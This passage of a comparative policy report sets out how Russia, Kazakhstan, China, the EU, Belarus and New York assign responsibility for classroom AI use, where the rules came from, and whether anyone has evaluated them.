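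Kazakhstan's summary gives teachers the right to assess pupils, choose content and make final decisions. It requires them to verify AI material but doesn't mention liability if they miss an error. The Chinese committee makes teachers responsible for supervising pupils' use of AI and bars them from using it as a substitute for teaching. It also gives separate duties to education departments, schools, parents and companies. Schools, for instance, must set up routine supervision, and companies must manage the security of their products.

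The EU ministers went furthest in sharing responsibility beyond the individual teacher. They too treat teachers' judgement and responsibility as essential, but they want the whole school and the wider system involved, "preventing undue burdens on individual teachers". They ask governments to take account of AI's effect on workload, and mention help from educational technologists. Their conclusions aren't binding, so they don't guarantee teachers any extra time. But the ministers do recognise the burden on teachers, which the Russian ministry's statements have not addressed.

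Human control is therefore common to these texts, but only the Russian one gives teachers such broad responsibility, at least as the press has reported it. The full document may give schools duties that the summaries omit. However, its title addresses teaching staff, so such duties would fit less naturally there than in the Chinese guide, which has a chapter for each group.

### Shared sources

In March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) released guidance for educators that, like Russia's recommendations, sorts uses of AI by traffic-light colors. *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (Gould, 2026) reported that grading was red, research yellow and translation green. Russia's recommendations also make translation green but treat grading differently. The similarities don't prove that one country copied the other, because a traffic light is an obvious way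 to present rules to teachers.

Kazakhstan is the only one of these countries with a stated international source for its approach. El.kz reported that UNESCO and OECD recommendations guided the ministry's concept for AI in schools. That concept came before the March document, so it shows a general influence rather than the origin of a particular rule. The EU ministers ask the Commission to keep working with both organisations, which also falls short of borrowing from them. The Chinese committee cites Communist Party and government documents.

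The published accounts of the Russian recommendations don't mention any foreign or international model. The one clear case of borrowing from Russia is the Belarusian guidance, which takes its definition of an AI system from a Russian technical standard. That doesn't mean Belarus also took its classroom rules from Russia.

### Whether the rules work in practice

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of any of these rulebooks. New York is the most likely to produce one soon. Its school system is preparing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots, and a coalition of pupils, parents, teachers and experts is due to report in April 2027.

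Schools apply to join the pilots, so those that take part may have keener teachers or better equipment than the rest. The city would therefore learn little about the tools by comparing their results with other schools'. If more classes apply than the cap allows, the city could choose among them by lot and compare the classes picked with those that were not. That would still not test the moratorium, which covers every pupil up to grade 8 at once and leaves no comparison group in the same grades.

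The early reports concern enforcement. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) found that, days before classes began, the city still hadn't made clear which tools the ban covered. In the same week, Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its pupils. According to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), such bans are technically very difficult to carry out because companies are building AI into so many of the programs schools already use.

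A 2025 study of phone rules in 30 English secondary schools suggests what a school rule can achieve. Pupils at schools that restricted phones used them less during the school day, but they didn't use them less overall or report better mental wellbeing. Rules on AI may work differently, because pupils who write their own paragraphs in class get the practice whatever they do at home.

Kazakhstan is moving in the opposite direction from New York. On 12 May 2026 its president signed a decree on bringing AI into schools, and the Government of Kazakhstan's *The Head of State has signed the Decree* said a plan for 2026–2029 would follow by July. El.kz's *How AI to be integrated into Kazakhstan’s schools* reported that officials were preparing pilot projects and reviewing a first group of 500 schools. If New York and Kazakhstan both measure what pupils can do without AI at the end of the year, the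 results could provide the evidence that Russia's ministry lacked when it set its limits. The Russian accounts mention no plan to evaluate those limits.
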